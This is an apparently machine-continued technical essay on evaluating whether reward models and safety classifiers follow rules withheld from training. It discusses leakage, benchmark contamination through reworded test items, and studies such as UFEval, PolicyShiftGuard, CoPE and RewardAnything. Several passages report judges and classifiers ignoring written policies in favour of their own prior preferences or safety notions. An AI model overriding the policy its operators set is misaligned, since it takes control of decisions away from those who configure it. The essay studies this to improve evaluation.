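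PrincipleBench shows how strong this effect can be. The Bradley–Terry model, which doesn't take the principles as input, ranked 89.5% of all pairs correctly, compared with 91.6% for the model that does. People generally prefer answers that are accurate, clear and free of repetition, so a model can learn most of these principles from their overall preferences. Deleting "avoidance of repetition" from the training data would have removed the phrase, but a model could still have learned most of the rule from the preference labels. A rule-blind model measures this leak directly because it can learn only from the labels.

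A withheld rule can also leak through test material that appears in training. Ashok Kumar and colleagues' essay scorer did better under withheld rubrics when its training included the test essays with their grades under other rubrics. Removing exact copies is not enough to prevent this, as Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed by deliberately training on reworded test questions in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*. They had a strong language model reword questions from well-known benchmarks until a standard check for overlapping text no longer matched them to the originals, then trained small models on the reworded questions and tested them on the original ones.

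| Benchmark | Model | Before | After training on reworded questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | Llama 2 13B | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| GSM-8K (school mathematics) | Llama 2 13B | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval (programming) | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0% | 81.1% |

Translating the MMLU questions and answer options into Chinese worked nearly as well, with a score of 80.9%. These are extreme cases, because the models trained on reworded or translated versions of the whole test, and in the MMLU experiment they went through them 16 times. An accidental leak would usually be much smaller, but the experiment shows that training on a reworded question can teach a model the answer to the original.

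In the sourcing example, the training set might include the question "By how much has the new bus lane shortened journeys?" with versions of the same two answers. If the sourced answer is preferred there under the rule "cite the original document where one exists", the model may just have memorized that preference. The developer can prevent this by assigning each prompt to training or testing before anyone rewords or translates it, and by keeping all its versions in the same set.

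Machine-written data needs particular care because it can reintroduce a withheld rule by accident. Yang and colleagues found reworded versions of 12.8% of the HumanEval problems in CodeAlpaca, a training set that GPT-3.5 had generated. Similarly, a language model asked to invent several hundred rules for good answers will probably write one about sources, even if the developer has withheld such a rule.

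### What the starting model already knows

The starting model was almost certainly trained on newspaper style guides, university advice on references and many complaints about missing citations. From these it learned what a source is and that readers often want one. Its makers may also have trained it on human preferences that favoured sourced answers. The developer can't remove the effects of this earlier training by splitting the reward-model data differently.

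The test requires some of this knowledge, because a model that doesn't know what a source is can't follow the rule. But a model that already prefers sourced answers without being asked can appear to be following the rule. Testing the starting model on the same pairs without the rule shows how strong that preference is.

Even when the held-out model is compared with the starting model, the rule may not be new. If the rule appeared thousands of times in the starting model's pretraining data, success on it is weak evidence that a model would follow a rule nobody has ever written down.

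### Unseen aspects that resemble trained ones

Two projects on evaluating generated text show how hard it is to decide whether a rule was new. Each trains a model to judge one quality, or aspect, at a time from a written definition, so an aspect is like a configuration with one rule.

The earlier project, *X-EVAL* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2023), trained a small language model on 14 aspects and tested it on 13 others. It counts aspects with the same name as different if they belong to different tasks. For example, naturalness in dialogue was a trained aspect, while naturalness in sentences written from a table of data appeared only in the test. The definition of the unseen aspect "interestingness" concerns holding the user's attention and making them want to continue the conversation. This is close to a paraphrase of the definition of the trained aspect "engagingness", which concerns maintaining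 interest and encouraging further interaction.

X-EVAL uses such resemblances deliberately. To judge an unseen aspect, it first finds the aspect with the most similar definition, judges the text on that aspect, and adds the result to its input. Training raised the average rank correlation between its scores and human ratings of individual chatbot replies from 0.247 to 0.398 on unseen aspects, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

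Most of this improvement must come from something other than similar trained aspects. Interestingness has a close match among the trained aspects, but it rose by 0.17, less than the 0.20 for specificity, which has no such match. Similarity helped a little at test time, since replacing the most similar helper aspect with a random one lowered the average from 0.398 to 0.381. Flexibility got worse for whole conversations, where its correlation fell from 0.424 to 0.324.

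In *UFEval*, Hong, Ying and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to 112 aspects of text and images. They collected about 60,000 pairs of outputs and 325,000 labels, most of them from GPT-4o, and trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL to decide which output was better on a given aspect or whether they were equal. They withheld 27 task-specific aspects, such as the appeal of a title or the fidelity of a translation. The tasks used to test the model on these aspects were also new to it.

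Three people labelled part of the test. The table gives each model's agreement with them on the 27 unseen aspects, grouped by type of task.

| Type of task | Starting model (7B) | UFEval (7B) | Larger untrained model (72B) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing text | 49.1% | 78.3% | 77.3% | 83.2% |
| Understanding images | 65.9% | 80.9% | 75.3% | 82.1% |
| Generating images | 46.0% | 66.1% | 53.8% | 74.2% |
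| Generating text with images | 44.3% | 90.6% | 83.7% | 93.1% |

Hong and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 83.2%, which seems to leave out image generation. The average across all four types is 79.0%, up from 51.3% for the starting model. They attribute this success largely to the links between aspects, which let the model carry over similar meanings and standards.

That explanation suggests there may be leakage, which Hong and colleagues check for in an appendix. They randomly paired training aspects with test aspects and measured each pair's ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Most scores were low, and they conclude that the two sets don't overlap.

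The check can't support that conclusion. One closely related training aspect is enough to leak an unseen one, even if most pairs are likely to be unrelated. The 57 training aspects and 27 unseen test aspects form 1,539 possible pairs. If every unseen aspect had an exact copy in training, fewer than 2% of those pairs would be copies, and a chart of the scores would look almost the same as if there were none. Hong and colleagues needed the highest score for each unseen aspect rather than the distribution across all pairs.

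Some of the unseen aspects closely resemble trained ones. "Coverage" is a trained aspect for summaries and an unseen one for titles, and in both cases it means whether the text captures the essential points. "Relevance" also appears in both lists, and so does engagement, under slightly different names. The unseen "originality" resembles the trained "creativity", defined as originality and imagination. The unseen "simplification" and the trained "clarity" are defined in nearly the same words, as plain language without complex vocabulary or convoluted sentences.

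A broader rule can imply a narrower one. Hong and colleagues count cultural bias among the familiar aspects, but it isn't on their list of training aspects. The list does include a general "bias" aspect, whose definition mentions cultural bias. On cultural bias in titles, UFEval agreed with GPT-4o's labels in 81.6% of 38 cases, compared with 31.6% for the starting model.

### Generalisation or leakage

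UFEval may never have tested its model on a new rule. In the writing tasks, training raised accuracy by 29 points on unseen aspects and by 28 points on familiar aspects in new tasks. The model should have gained less on the unseen aspects if training had withheld anything important about them.

This can also be read as the generalisation a developer wants. Judging whether a title covers an article's main points is a different task from judging whether a summary does, and UFEval had no examples of the title task. Customers rarely write rules that have nothing in common with earlier ones. If their new rules are about as close to the old ones as UFEval's unseen aspects were to its trained ones, its accuracy on the unseen aspects is a reasonable forecast of accuracy on the new rules, whatever one calls the ability behind it.

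The results for individual aspects don't fit a simple leakage explanation either. The three unseen writing aspects that share a name with a trained one gained 31 points on average, and the other eight gained 29. Each aspect has only about 40 human-labelled comparisons, so this check is rough, but it shows no sign that a shared name made much difference.

A general improvement in judging would explain both the equal gains and the weak effect of resemblance. With the order of the two outputs swapped, the starting model gave the same verdict in only 20.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the type of task, while UFEval did so in 75.5% to 89.8%. A model that learned to compare outputs without being swayed by their order would improve on familiar and unfamiliar aspects alike, even if it learned nothing about any aspect.

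The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL is a useful second baseline because it had no such training and was still fairly consistent, at 70.0% to 86.6%. It averaged 72.5% on the unseen aspects, about six points below UFEval. Because it is ten times larger, the six-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of training. But the gap does suggest that UFEval learned much less about applying definitions than its 28-point gain over the small starting model implies.

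UFEval is good evidence that training a judge on many aspects makes it better at judging related ones, but weak evidence that the judge follows an unfamiliar rule. Training and testing a version without the aspects' names and definitions would help show whether the judge relies on them. If that version also gained 25 points, the definitions would have contributed little.

### Comparing rules before training

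A developer can look for leaks before training. The easiest method is to count shared words. The table gives the ROUGE-L score between the withheld rule "every figure must have a source" and each of five possible training rules. Each score is twice the number of words in the longest sequence the two rules share, divided by the total number of words in both.

| Training rule | ROUGE-L | Relation to the withheld rule |
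|---|---|---|
| Never state a number without saying where it comes from | 0.13 | Paraphrase |
| Make every claim checkable | 0.20 | Broader rule |
| Every quotation must name its speaker | 0.33 | Same family |
| No figure may have a source | 0.67 | Opposite |
| Every joke must have a point | 0.67 | None |

The method ranks the paraphrase last and ties a rule about jokes with the opposite rule. Requiring longer matches doesn't solve the problem. According to Yang and colleagues, GPT-3's developers looked for runs of 13 shared words, and GPT-4's developers looked for 50 shared characters. The withheld rule has six words and 31 characters, so neither method could find even an exact copy of it. Shared wording also causes false matches, as when two different algebra questions in MMLU look like a match because they offer the same four answer options.

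Embeddings capture more of the meaning. A language model turns each rule into a long list of numbers, and rules with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity between two lists, which has a maximum of 1, would probably be high for the paraphrase and low for the rule about jokes. It is hard to choose the score at which two rules count as the same. Yang and colleagues had difficulty using embeddings to distinguish a reworded history question from other questions about American history.

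Wang and colleagues faced the same choice when they looked for principles on which several annotators agreed. They treated two principles as equivalent if their similarity was above 0.8, because spot checks suggested that this threshold matched synonyms without requiring identical words. This left 33,000 training samples, whereas a threshold of 0.7 would have left 95,000 and one of 0.9 only 11,000. Each step of 0.1 changed the number about threefold, so a developer could make a withheld rule look new or old by moving the threshold. A better approach is to list the five nearest training rules for each withheld rule and read them.

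Yang and colleagues combine embeddings with a judge. For each test question, their program picks the most similar training items and asks a strong model such as GPT-4 whether each is a reworded version of the question. A developer can do the same with rules but has to ask different questions, because "make every claim checkable" isn't a rewording of the sourcing rule:

1. Would an answer that follows the training rule always follow the withheld rule?
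2. Would an answer that follows the withheld rule always follow the training rule?
3. Would following one rule mean breaking the other?

A yes to the first question indicates a broader or stricter rule, a yes to the second indicates a narrower or weaker one, and a yes to both indicates a paraphrase. The third question identifies opposite rules. The judge can check all 66 pairs that 12 rules produce, but Wang and colleagues' 1,414 principles produce about a million, so an embedding search has to narrow them down first.

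Judges make mistakes, so when a judge decides that a training rule doesn't imply the withheld rule, the developer should ask for a counterexample. To show that the quotation rule doesn't imply the sourcing rule, the judge could write an answer that names every speaker but gives an unsourced figure. A person can check such an example in seconds. Checking training rules one at a time can still miss a leak, because two rules can together imply the withheld rule even if neither does alone. Comparing rules also won't find leaks through labels or pretraining.

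### Getting further from the training rules

Once the developer has found the rules related to a withheld rule, they can remove them all from training, but this works only if the clusters group rules by what they reward. "Make every claim checkable" might be grouped under accuracy, for example, and stay in training when the developer removes the whole sourcing cluster. The developer also has to withhold each cluster as a unit. For AdaGuard, Kazemi Rad and colleagues withheld only one category from each cluster and kept the rest in training.

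A developer who doesn't want to lose training data by removing clusters can leave the related rules in and measure how much they matter. For each withheld rule, the developer plots the gap between the fully trained reference and the held-out model against how often the rule picks the same winner as its closest training rule.

Suppose the gap is about 3 points for rules whose nearest relative agrees with them 90% of the time, 10 points at 70%, and 17 points at 50%. The average over all the rules might be 8 points, but the developer should expect a gap of about 17 points on a rule without relatives. If the gap were 8 points at every distance, resemblance to training rules would not explain the held-out model's performance. Twelve rules give only 12 data points, so the slope will be uncertain, and the developer should show the data points along with any fitted line.

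The cleanest test uses rules that nobody would think of as marks of quality. "Prefer the answer that mentions a colour" is one example, and "prefer the answer whose last sentence is shorter" is another. A general sense of what makes a good answer is no help with either. The developer can build the test as follows:

1. Choose features that code can detect and that have nothing to do with quality.
2. Toss a coin for each feature to decide whether the rule asks for it or forbids it.
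3. Choose pairs in which the better answer has the feature about half the time.
4. Test every pair under the rule and under its opposite.

A model that ignores the rule will then get exactly half of the verdicts right. The starting model learned what colours are in pretraining, but pretraining is unlikely to have made it prefer answers about bus lanes that mention one. The training set is unlikely to contain a paraphrase of the rule by accident, and the developer can use the same code to check that answers mentioning a colour don't win more often in that set.

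Arbitrary rules can still leak into each other. If the developer trains the model on "prefer the answer that mentions an animal" and a hundred similar rules, the model learns the pattern, and the only new part of the withheld rule "prefer the answer that mentions a colour" is the word "colour". The developer therefore needs to group arbitrary rules into families and withhold whole families, just as with natural rules.

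Arbitrary rules also tend to be easy to apply. Finding a colour in an answer takes far less judgment than deciding whether the answer is tactful, so a model could follow every arbitrary rule and still fail on tact. The developer should therefore test arbitrary rules alongside natural ones. If the held-out model follows "every figure must have a source" but ignores a colour rule that the fully trained reference follows, leakage probably explains much of its success with sources.

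## Training that helps with unseen rules

How well a reward model follows a withheld rule depends partly on how the developer trained it on the other rules. Training can reward the model for using its configuration or leave the configuration almost irrelevant. Most attempts to train models to use their configuration come from work on safety classifiers, and only some of them test the model on rules absent from training.

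### Why a model can ignore its rules

Suppose that most pairs of answers in a training set have a usual winner, which nearly every configuration favours. In a share f of the comparisons, the configuration makes the other answer win. A model that ignores the configuration can still learn which answer usually wins and how often it loses. Its lowest possible average loss is

−(1 − f) × ln(1 − f) − f × ln f

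If f is 5%, this model gets 95% of verdicts right with a loss of about 0.20, so applying every configuration perfectly would lower the loss by only 0.20. If f is 50%, the model can do no better than guess and its loss is 0.69, so applying every configuration perfectly would lower the loss about three and a half times as much. At 5%, reversals may also be no more common than labelling mistakes, which would make them harder to learn from.

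A good solution usually looks better than a bad one even without the problem, so training does little to teach a reward model to check the solution against the problem. This may be why Xu and colleagues saw little change in a reward model's scores when they deleted the problem from its input.

Models also rely on their own preferences when a criterion contradicts them. *Omni-Reward* (2025) first had each model choose between answers without a criterion, then split the cases by whether that choice agreed or conflicted with the written criterion. When the models received the criterion, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 26.32% lower on the conflicting cases than on the others, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 18.50% lower. Some of the gap may reflect difficulty, because a case that a model gets wrong without the criterion may be hard with it too.

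Putting rules into the training input isn't enough by itself to make a model follow unseen rules. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that adding policies to a small safety classifier's training data raised its score on PolicyGuardBench, Wen and colleagues' test of agents on websites, from 64.78 to 70.26. However, the added policies came from that benchmark's own training set, which can share policies with its test set. The gains on two other benchmarks were minor.

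The more direct remedy is to raise f, by showing the model the same material under rules that require opposite verdicts.

### One image under two policies

Song and colleagues built their classifier, PolicyShiftGuard, around this idea. Their policies cover seven categories of risk, including violence, privacy, and drugs and other regulated goods. Each policy applies one category to a particular setting, such as a school or a newsroom. For example, an online pharmacy's policy blocks images of hard drugs or of a person consuming any substance, while a policy for regions where cannabis is legal blocks only images of hard drugs. The first policy therefore blocks a photo of someone smoking a cigarette, but the second allows it.

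Code works out each verdict from recorded facts about the image, so one annotated image can be labeled under any number of policies.

Every prompt contains seven policies, one per category, and the image is unsafe if it violates any of them. The classifier answers "false" for a safe image, or "true" with the number of a violated category for an unsafe one. The test has 1,000 cases under 16 policies used in training and 1,000 under 12 held-out policies. All seven categories appear in training, so the held-out cases test new policies in familiar categories.

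Training has two stages. The first uses 3,000 examples under the 16 familiar policies. The policy determines the verdict in 2,000 of them, and the other 1,000 are clearly safe or clearly unsafe images. This stage shuffles the policies' order, names and category numbers, and changes the correct answer to match. Without the shuffling, a classifier could learn that the third policy in the list usually blocks, or that a certain name means a strict policy.

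The second stage uses 1,908 matched pairs, drawing on 14 further policies that never appear in the test. Both halves of a pair show the same image and concern the same category, but one policy blocks the image and the other allows it. The classifier learns to give the right answer to each half, as in ordinary training, and a further term compares the two:

pair loss = max(0, k − (s_block − s_allow))

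Here s_block and s_allow are the model's scores for the verdict "unsafe" under the blocking and allowing policies, and k is the gap the developer wants between them. If k is 2 and the scores are 1.5 and 1.2, the gap is 0.3, so the loss is 1.7. The loss is zero once the gap reaches 2.

A model that scores the image alone gives the same score under both policies, so its pair loss stays at k however well it detects danger. Stricter scoring doesn't help either, because it raises both scores equally. The model can lower this loss only by responding to the difference between the policies.

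### Which parts of the training helped

Song and colleagues trained versions of the classifier without some of these components, at two sizes. The table gives F1 averaged over familiar and held-out policies.

| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| First stage, no shuffling | 64.6 | 65.7 |
| First stage, with shuffling | 65.8 | 72.9 |
| Both stages, no pair loss | 56.1 | 59.2 |
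| Both stages, with pair loss | 66.7 | 76.9 |

Removing the pair loss lowers the larger model's score by 17.7 points and the smaller model's by 10.6. Both models end up worse than they were after the first stage, so the gain didn't come from more training data. This decline is odd because a model that ignores the policy must get half of each matched pair wrong, so ordinary training should discourage ignoring the policy even without the pair loss. Song and colleagues don't explain the decline. They repeated the evaluation but not the training for their main results, so differences between training runs could account for part of such gaps.

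Shuffling raised the larger model's average F1 by 7.2 points but lowered its Policy Shift Score on held-out policies from 67.2 to 57.5. This score is stricter than F1 because it requires the right verdict on both sides of a policy change. The second stage then raised the score to 70.4, only 3.2 points above the version with neither shuffling nor a second stage. Training a model with the pair loss but without shuffling would test whether shuffling is worth keeping.

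The second stage helped with held-out policies only in the larger model, where F1 on those policies rose from 57.9 to 67.0. In the smaller model, F1 went from 46.4 to 47.8 and the Policy Shift Score fell from 52.2 to 50.5. On familiar policies, the larger model's Policy Shift Score fell from 83.1 to 73.8.

Some of the larger model's gain may come from training on policies that resemble the held-out ones. The second stage includes a policy for an anti-addiction education site, which is the same as the held-out pharmacy policy except that it also blocks cannabis. It also includes a policy for political news, which blocks the same kinds of text as the held-out anti-spam policy except that it doesn't block web links. No held-out policy appears in training, but these two are similar enough to raise the problem described in the previous section.

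One held-out policy has no similar policy in the training data. It belongs to an identity-checking service and blocks every image that does *not* show an identity document or bank card, whereas the privacy policies in both training stages block images that do. PolicyShiftGuard's larger version got 15.3% of the 150 cases in this category right, compared with at least 72.6% in each of the other six. Gemini 3 Flash got 92.0% right, so the policy is clear enough to follow. PolicyShiftGuard applied variations on familiar rules much better than a rule that reversed them.

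PolicyShiftGuard's result on another team's policies is more encouraging. On the five image policies from *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, the larger version averaged 61.7, compared with 48.7 for its starting model, though the test is small.

### Policies that contradict each other

In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a text classifier with 9 billion parameters on conflicting policies, a method they call contradictory example training. The same post can break a strict hate speech policy and comply with a permissive one, and the training data contains both verdicts. A classifier that learns one general idea of hate speech will therefore get many of the training examples wrong.

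The method needs policies with clear answers. If a policy only bans "offensive content about protected groups", a classifier can do well by relying on a general sense of what people find offensive. If it lists the groups and defines the banned statements, and the list is unusual, the classifier has to use the text. Chakrabarti and colleagues make policies clearer by a procedure they call binocular labelling:

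1. Write a policy and have a language model reword it without changing its meaning.
2. Label the same posts under both versions with an AI moderation tool.
3. Have people examine only the posts where the two labels differ, correct those labels, and revise the policy wherever its wording caused the disagreement.
4. Repeat until the two sets of labels match with an F1 above 0.9.

This procedure needs much less human labelling because people read only the disputed posts. However, the same tool produces both sets of labels, so if it makes the same mistake with both versions of a policy, the policy can pass even though people would disagree about it. A developer could still use the procedure on rules such as "use formal language" before training a reward model, and keep the reworded versions for the test.

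For each of seven areas of harm, Chakrabarti and colleagues wrote one moderate policy and four stricter or looser versions. In some areas, they also made three to five versions of each of these policies by removing a definition or subcategory, such as one protected group. Those areas had about 15 to 25 policies each.

CoPE was tested on randomly selected policy versions and posts that had been held out of its training. On hate speech, it reached an F1 of 91%, compared with 87% for GPT-4o, a far larger general model. On harassment, its weakest area, CoPE reached 73% and GPT-4o 30%.

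But a policy held out at random from such a collection can differ from a training policy by only one protected group. The test mostly holds out limits and exceptions, while every area of harm stays in training. Chakrabarti and colleagues expect the classifier to handle any policy between their strictest and most permissive versions. Their test fits that claim but doesn't cover rules outside that range.

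CoPE scored 84% on Ethos, an outside hate speech dataset, matching GPT-4o. Two classifiers with their own fixed categories scored 82% and 83%, so a model can score well on this test without following the policy closely. The published comparisons include neither CoPE's starting model nor a version trained without contradictory policies, so it is unclear how much the contradictions contributed.

### Questions about neighbouring categories

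*Shieldstral* describes a third way to make a model read its rules. Its classifier has 3 billion parameters and answers one question about a text or image. A language model creates the training examples. Given a harmless text and two neighbouring categories, such as physical violence and kidnapping, it rewrites the text to fit only the first and writes a question about each category. The correct answers are "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second, whereas a classifier that only detects danger would answer "yes" to both.

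The training data contains about 4.4 million examples made this way and 45.2 million text examples from public datasets. The near-miss test described earlier instead keeps the question fixed and changes the text. The table gives results on a validation set built like that test.

| Training | Violations found (recall) | "Yes" answers that were right (precision) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data only | 46.0% | 90.8% | 61.1 |
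| Public and generated data | 95.0% | 75.9% | 84.4 |
| Merged model | 85.7% | 92.0% | 88.7 |

Adding the generated examples raised F1 by 23.3 points to 84.4, but it made the classifier worse at rejecting near misses. Before safety training, the starting model answered "no" every time and was right in 37.8% of cases, so the correct answer is "yes" in the other 62.2%. These shares imply that the classifier wrongly accepted less than 10% of the near misses when trained on public data alone, and about half after training on the generated examples as well. Answering "yes" every time would give an F1 of about 77, so 84.4 is less impressive than it seems.

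One possible cause is an imbalance in the generated data. A text that fits a narrow category also fits the broader ones above it, and the developers added a "yes" example for each of those, so the classifier may have learned to favor "yes". The developers fixed most of the problem by merging the weights of three models: the one trained on all the data, the one trained on public data, and a general instruction-following model. The merged model accepted only about one near miss in eight and scored 91.3 on the final test.

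*Shieldstral* tests new definitions more than new subjects. Its developers designed the test categories separately from the training categories, and no narrow category matches a training one exactly. But 10 of the 12 broad classes have a loose counterpart in training, such as "indiscriminate weapons" for the test's weapons of mass destruction. Separate scores for the other two classes would better measure how the model handles unfamiliar rules than the average does.

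*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes training pairs that keep the criterion fixed and change the answer. For example, under a safety criterion, one answer explains how to pickpocket and the other refuses, so the correct verdict changes. Such pairs can teach a judge what a criterion requires, but they don't teach it to notice when the criterion changes, because the criterion is the same within each pair.

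### Matched pairs for a reward model

Each matched pair for a reward model needs two answers and two configurations. In the 12-rule example, the developer can use a short, unsourced answer A and a longer answer B that cites an original document. A wins under "prefer the shorter answer", and B wins when "cite the original document where one exists" ranks above that rule.

The pair loss carries over as well. Its two scores become the margins of B over A with and without the added rule, and their difference is the reward shift:

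pair loss = max(0, k − (m(c + rule) − m(c)))

This version trains the reward shift directly when the added rule should favour B. It is an untested adaptation of Song and colleagues' loss, which they used only for classifiers.

If the winner changes in every matched pair, a model could learn that any extra rule reverses the verdict, regardless of what the rule requires. The developer also needs pairs in which the added rule should not change the margin, such as a sourcing rule applied to two answers without figures or documents. The loss on those pairs should penalise any change in the margin.

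PolicyShiftGuard's failure on the identity-checking policy suggests training on some reversed rules as well, though not the reverse of the withheld rule. Shieldstral did something similar for images, phrasing about 30% of its questions in reverse, as in "Is this image safe from violence?"

The fully trained reference must have the same kind of training as the held-out model. Otherwise, the gap between them would reflect both the effect of withholding the rule and the effect of matched pairs. The extra training can be short. The second stage for the larger PolicyShiftGuard took 41 minutes on four graphics processors, so a developer could probably repeat something similar for each fold.

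### Copying judgments or rewarding good ones

The evidence conflicts on how a model should learn from such data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce a given answer word for word. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and a program rewards the better ones.

Yu and colleagues trained RewardAnything by reinforcement learning. For each principle and set of answers, the model writes several evaluations, each with reasoning, scores and a ranking. A program rewards evaluations that come close to the judges' agreed scores and ranking, and training makes the better of these evaluations more likely. Placing a 5-point answer below a 2-point one lowers the reward more than swapping answers worth 2 points and 1 point.

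They then changed one part at a time and tested each version on the 50 withheld principles.

| Version | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Full RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| Reward only for exact matches | 78.2% |
| No written reasoning at test time | 73.9% |
| Trained on pairs instead of ranked lists | 73.2% |
| Starting model | 71.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the same data | 62.3% |

The model scored nine points lower after supervised fine-tuning than with no training. Yu and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned model memorised the training data, while reinforcement learning led to better generalisation. Fine-tuning may also have taught the model to skip reasoning, since the training data they describe contains scores and rankings but no written reasoning. Skipping reasoning is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because the full model still scored 73.9% without it.

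Results from two image classifiers support the same conclusion. The reinforcement-learning classifier from *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* scored about three points below its starting model on the five image policies. QwenGuard, an earlier classifier trained on the same data by supervised fine-tuning, scored about 16 points below the starting model in Song and colleagues' comparison.

PolicyShiftGuard is the exception, because both of its training stages are supervised and it gained 13 points on those same policies. This is plausibly because the same image appears in its training data with opposite labels, so memorising a verdict for each image doesn't work. RewardAnything's training data probably does less to prevent memorisation, because the language models wrote new answers for each principle, and the same answers would rarely appear under two principles that rank them differently.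 If this is right, supervised fine-tuning is risky mainly when the training data lets a model score well without using the rules. No experiment described here has tested this by comparing a reward model fine-tuned with matched pairs to one fine-tuned without them.

### Whether written reasoning helps

RewardAnything lost eight points when it had to give scores without reasoning first. But Yu and colleagues had trained the model to reason and removed the reasoning only at test time. A model trained from the start to answer directly might have lost less.

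Song and colleagues made the fairer comparison by training two versions on the same 3,000 examples in the first stage. One was trained to give only a verdict, and the other to write a short explanation before it. The version without explanations had a higher average F1 at both model sizes, 72.9 against 64.0 for the larger model and 65.8 against 61.5 for the smaller. On held-out policies, the larger model's Policy Shift Score was 57.5 without explanations and 41.4 with them.

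In the second stage the gap for the larger model grew, with scores of 76.9 without reasoning and 64.6 with it. But the reasoning version also used reinforcement learning and had no pair loss, so reasoning may not be the cause of its lower score.

Reasoning did help models without this training respond to a change of policy. On the same test, reasoning instead of answering directly raised the average Policy Shift Score of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model from 18.6 to 29.8, and that of a 4-billion-parameter model from 4.4 to 17.8. In *LPG*, reasoning also made a general model more likely to change its verdict after the violated rule was deleted. PolicyShiftGuard's poor result therefore seems to come from how it learned to reason.

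One possible cause is that a language model wrote the explanations after the researchers gave it the correct answer, the policy and the recorded facts about the image. PolicyShiftGuard therefore learned to imitate justifications of known answers, which may be poor practice for finding an unknown one. The length of the explanations could also matter. A direct verdict takes about five tokens (words or parts of words), while an explanation takes three sentences, so most of the supervised training goes into reproducing the explanation.

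The tasks also differ. RewardAnything has to rank up to ten long answers, and writing notes on each may help it keep track. PolicyShiftGuard often needs only to check a short list of banned things once it has recognised what is in an image. These explanations are guesses, and the two experiments differ in too many ways to show which is right.

A developer could separate the effects of the training method and written reasoning by training four versions of a generative reward model on the same matched pairs, one for each combination of supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, with or without reasoning. Testing all four on the same withheld rules, with several random seeds, would show which choice matters and whether the two interact. Even if written reasoning helps, it may be too slow for a reward model that has to score millions of answers. In Song and colleagues' test, the 35-billion-parameter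 Qwen model took about 13 seconds per image with reasoning and 0.12 seconds without it.

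## How to read partial success

A held-out model will rarely follow a withheld rule perfectly or ignore it completely. In the invented results for the 12-rule example, the held-out model got 76% of its verdicts right, compared with 68% for the starting model and 92% for the fully trained reference. Several faults can produce a score like that, and they have different remedies. Most of the follow-up tests for distinguishing them need new test pairs or configurations but no further training.

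### A shift that is too small

Suppose that adding "every figure must have a source" moves the held-out model's margin towards the sourced answer by 1.5 points on average, and the reference model's by 3.0. The held-out model may shift every pair half as far as the reference model does, or it may shift half of the pairs by 3.0 and the rest not at all. Both give the same average, so the developer should plot the two models' shifts against each other, with one point per pair.

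If the points lie near a line with a slope of one half, and the two models' shifts are about equal on familiar rules, the model detects sourced answers but gives the rule too little weight. The developer can then state the rule's priority, as in "this rule overrides all the others", and see whether the shift grows. If the points form two clusters, the developer should read the pairs that didn't shift. They may have something in common, such as sources named in the running text instead of in brackets.

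### Right on clear cases, wrong at the threshold

Most test pairs for the sourcing rule set a fully sourced answer against one with no sources. A model that scores answers in proportion to their number of sources will get these pairs right, but it isn't following a rule that requires full sourcing.

To test whether the reward model treats an all-or-nothing rule as a matter of degree, the developer takes one answer with ten figures, makes versions with 0, 5, 9 and 10 of them sourced, and compares each version with the same unsourced rival. If the rule requires a source for every figure, only the last version follows it, so the reward shift should be near zero for the first three and large for the last. Shifts of 0, 0.9, 1.6 and 1.8 would mean that the model treats the requirement as a preference for more sources.

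The reference should be tested on the same ladder. If its shifts also increase smoothly, the cause is probably that the training pairs contained too few near misses, not that the rule was withheld.

### Shifts on pairs the rule does not touch

When neither answer contains a figure, the sourcing rule should not change the margin. Suppose it moves the margin by 0.8 towards the more formal answer. Testing a second rule that doesn't apply either, such as "every quotation must name its speaker" for two answers without quotations, helps to find the cause. If the second rule moves the margin just as far, the model favours formal answers whenever it is given a strict-sounding rule. If only the sourcing rule has this effect, the model has probably learned a broader version of that rule, such as a preference for anything that looks scholarly.

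This fault also inflates the main result. If the answers in the ordinary test pairs differ in formality by a similar amount, about 0.8 points of a 2.0-point shift come from formality rather than sources.

### Followed alone, lost among other rules

A model may follow the withheld rule when it is the only one in the configuration but not when it is one of ten. The cause could be the length of the list or a conflict between rules. To test length, the developer adds rules that both answers already follow, one at a time. These rules don't change the correct margin, so if the shift falls from 2.0 to 0.7 as the list grows, length is the problem. If the shift stays about the same through those additions but drops sharply when "prefer the shorter answer" is added at a lower rank, the model is handling priorities badly.

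A rule the reward model was trained on should go through the same steps. If that rule's effect weakens just as much, the model has trouble with long lists in general, and the result provides little evidence about how it handles unseen rules.

### Followed only when it agrees with ordinary ideas of safety

The most detailed evidence on this pattern comes from language-model judges. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested how well 13 judges, including three built for safety classification, could decide whether a user's request was unsafe under a written policy. The base policy covered five subjects, among them self-harm, sexual content and misinformation, and generally allowed neutral information. One variant made all self-harm content safe and all sexual content unsafe. A stricter variant made any mention of the five subjects unsafe, even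 a request for self-harm resources.

Alloula and colleagues call a judge's readiness to change its verdicts steerability:

steerability = requests with different verdicts under the two policies / all requests

When the policy was changed, the correct verdict changed for more than 15% of the 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, but the judges changed their verdicts for only 5% on average. Their accuracy was up to 15 points lower than under the base policy. Removing the base policy from the prompt changed accuracy by no more than about two points. The base policy evidently matched what the judges would have decided anyway, so a high score under it is no evidence that they read it.

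The low steerability could mean that the judges are bad at following unusual instructions. Alloula and colleagues checked this with an absurd policy under which only ball sports are unsafe. Most judges were right on more than 95% of a set of texts about sports and other harmless topics. When the researchers applied the sports policy to the multilingual requests, none of which mention sport, most judges correctly called even the harmful ones safe. The Claude models, the small model Tiny Aya and the safety classifier Nemotron made mistakes on more than 15% of them.

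In another check, the judges sorted requests into categories "1" and "2" under the same definitions, with no mention of safety. Steerability more than doubled but stayed below the target. The judges therefore understood the definitions and the requests well enough to change more verdicts than they did when asked about safety.

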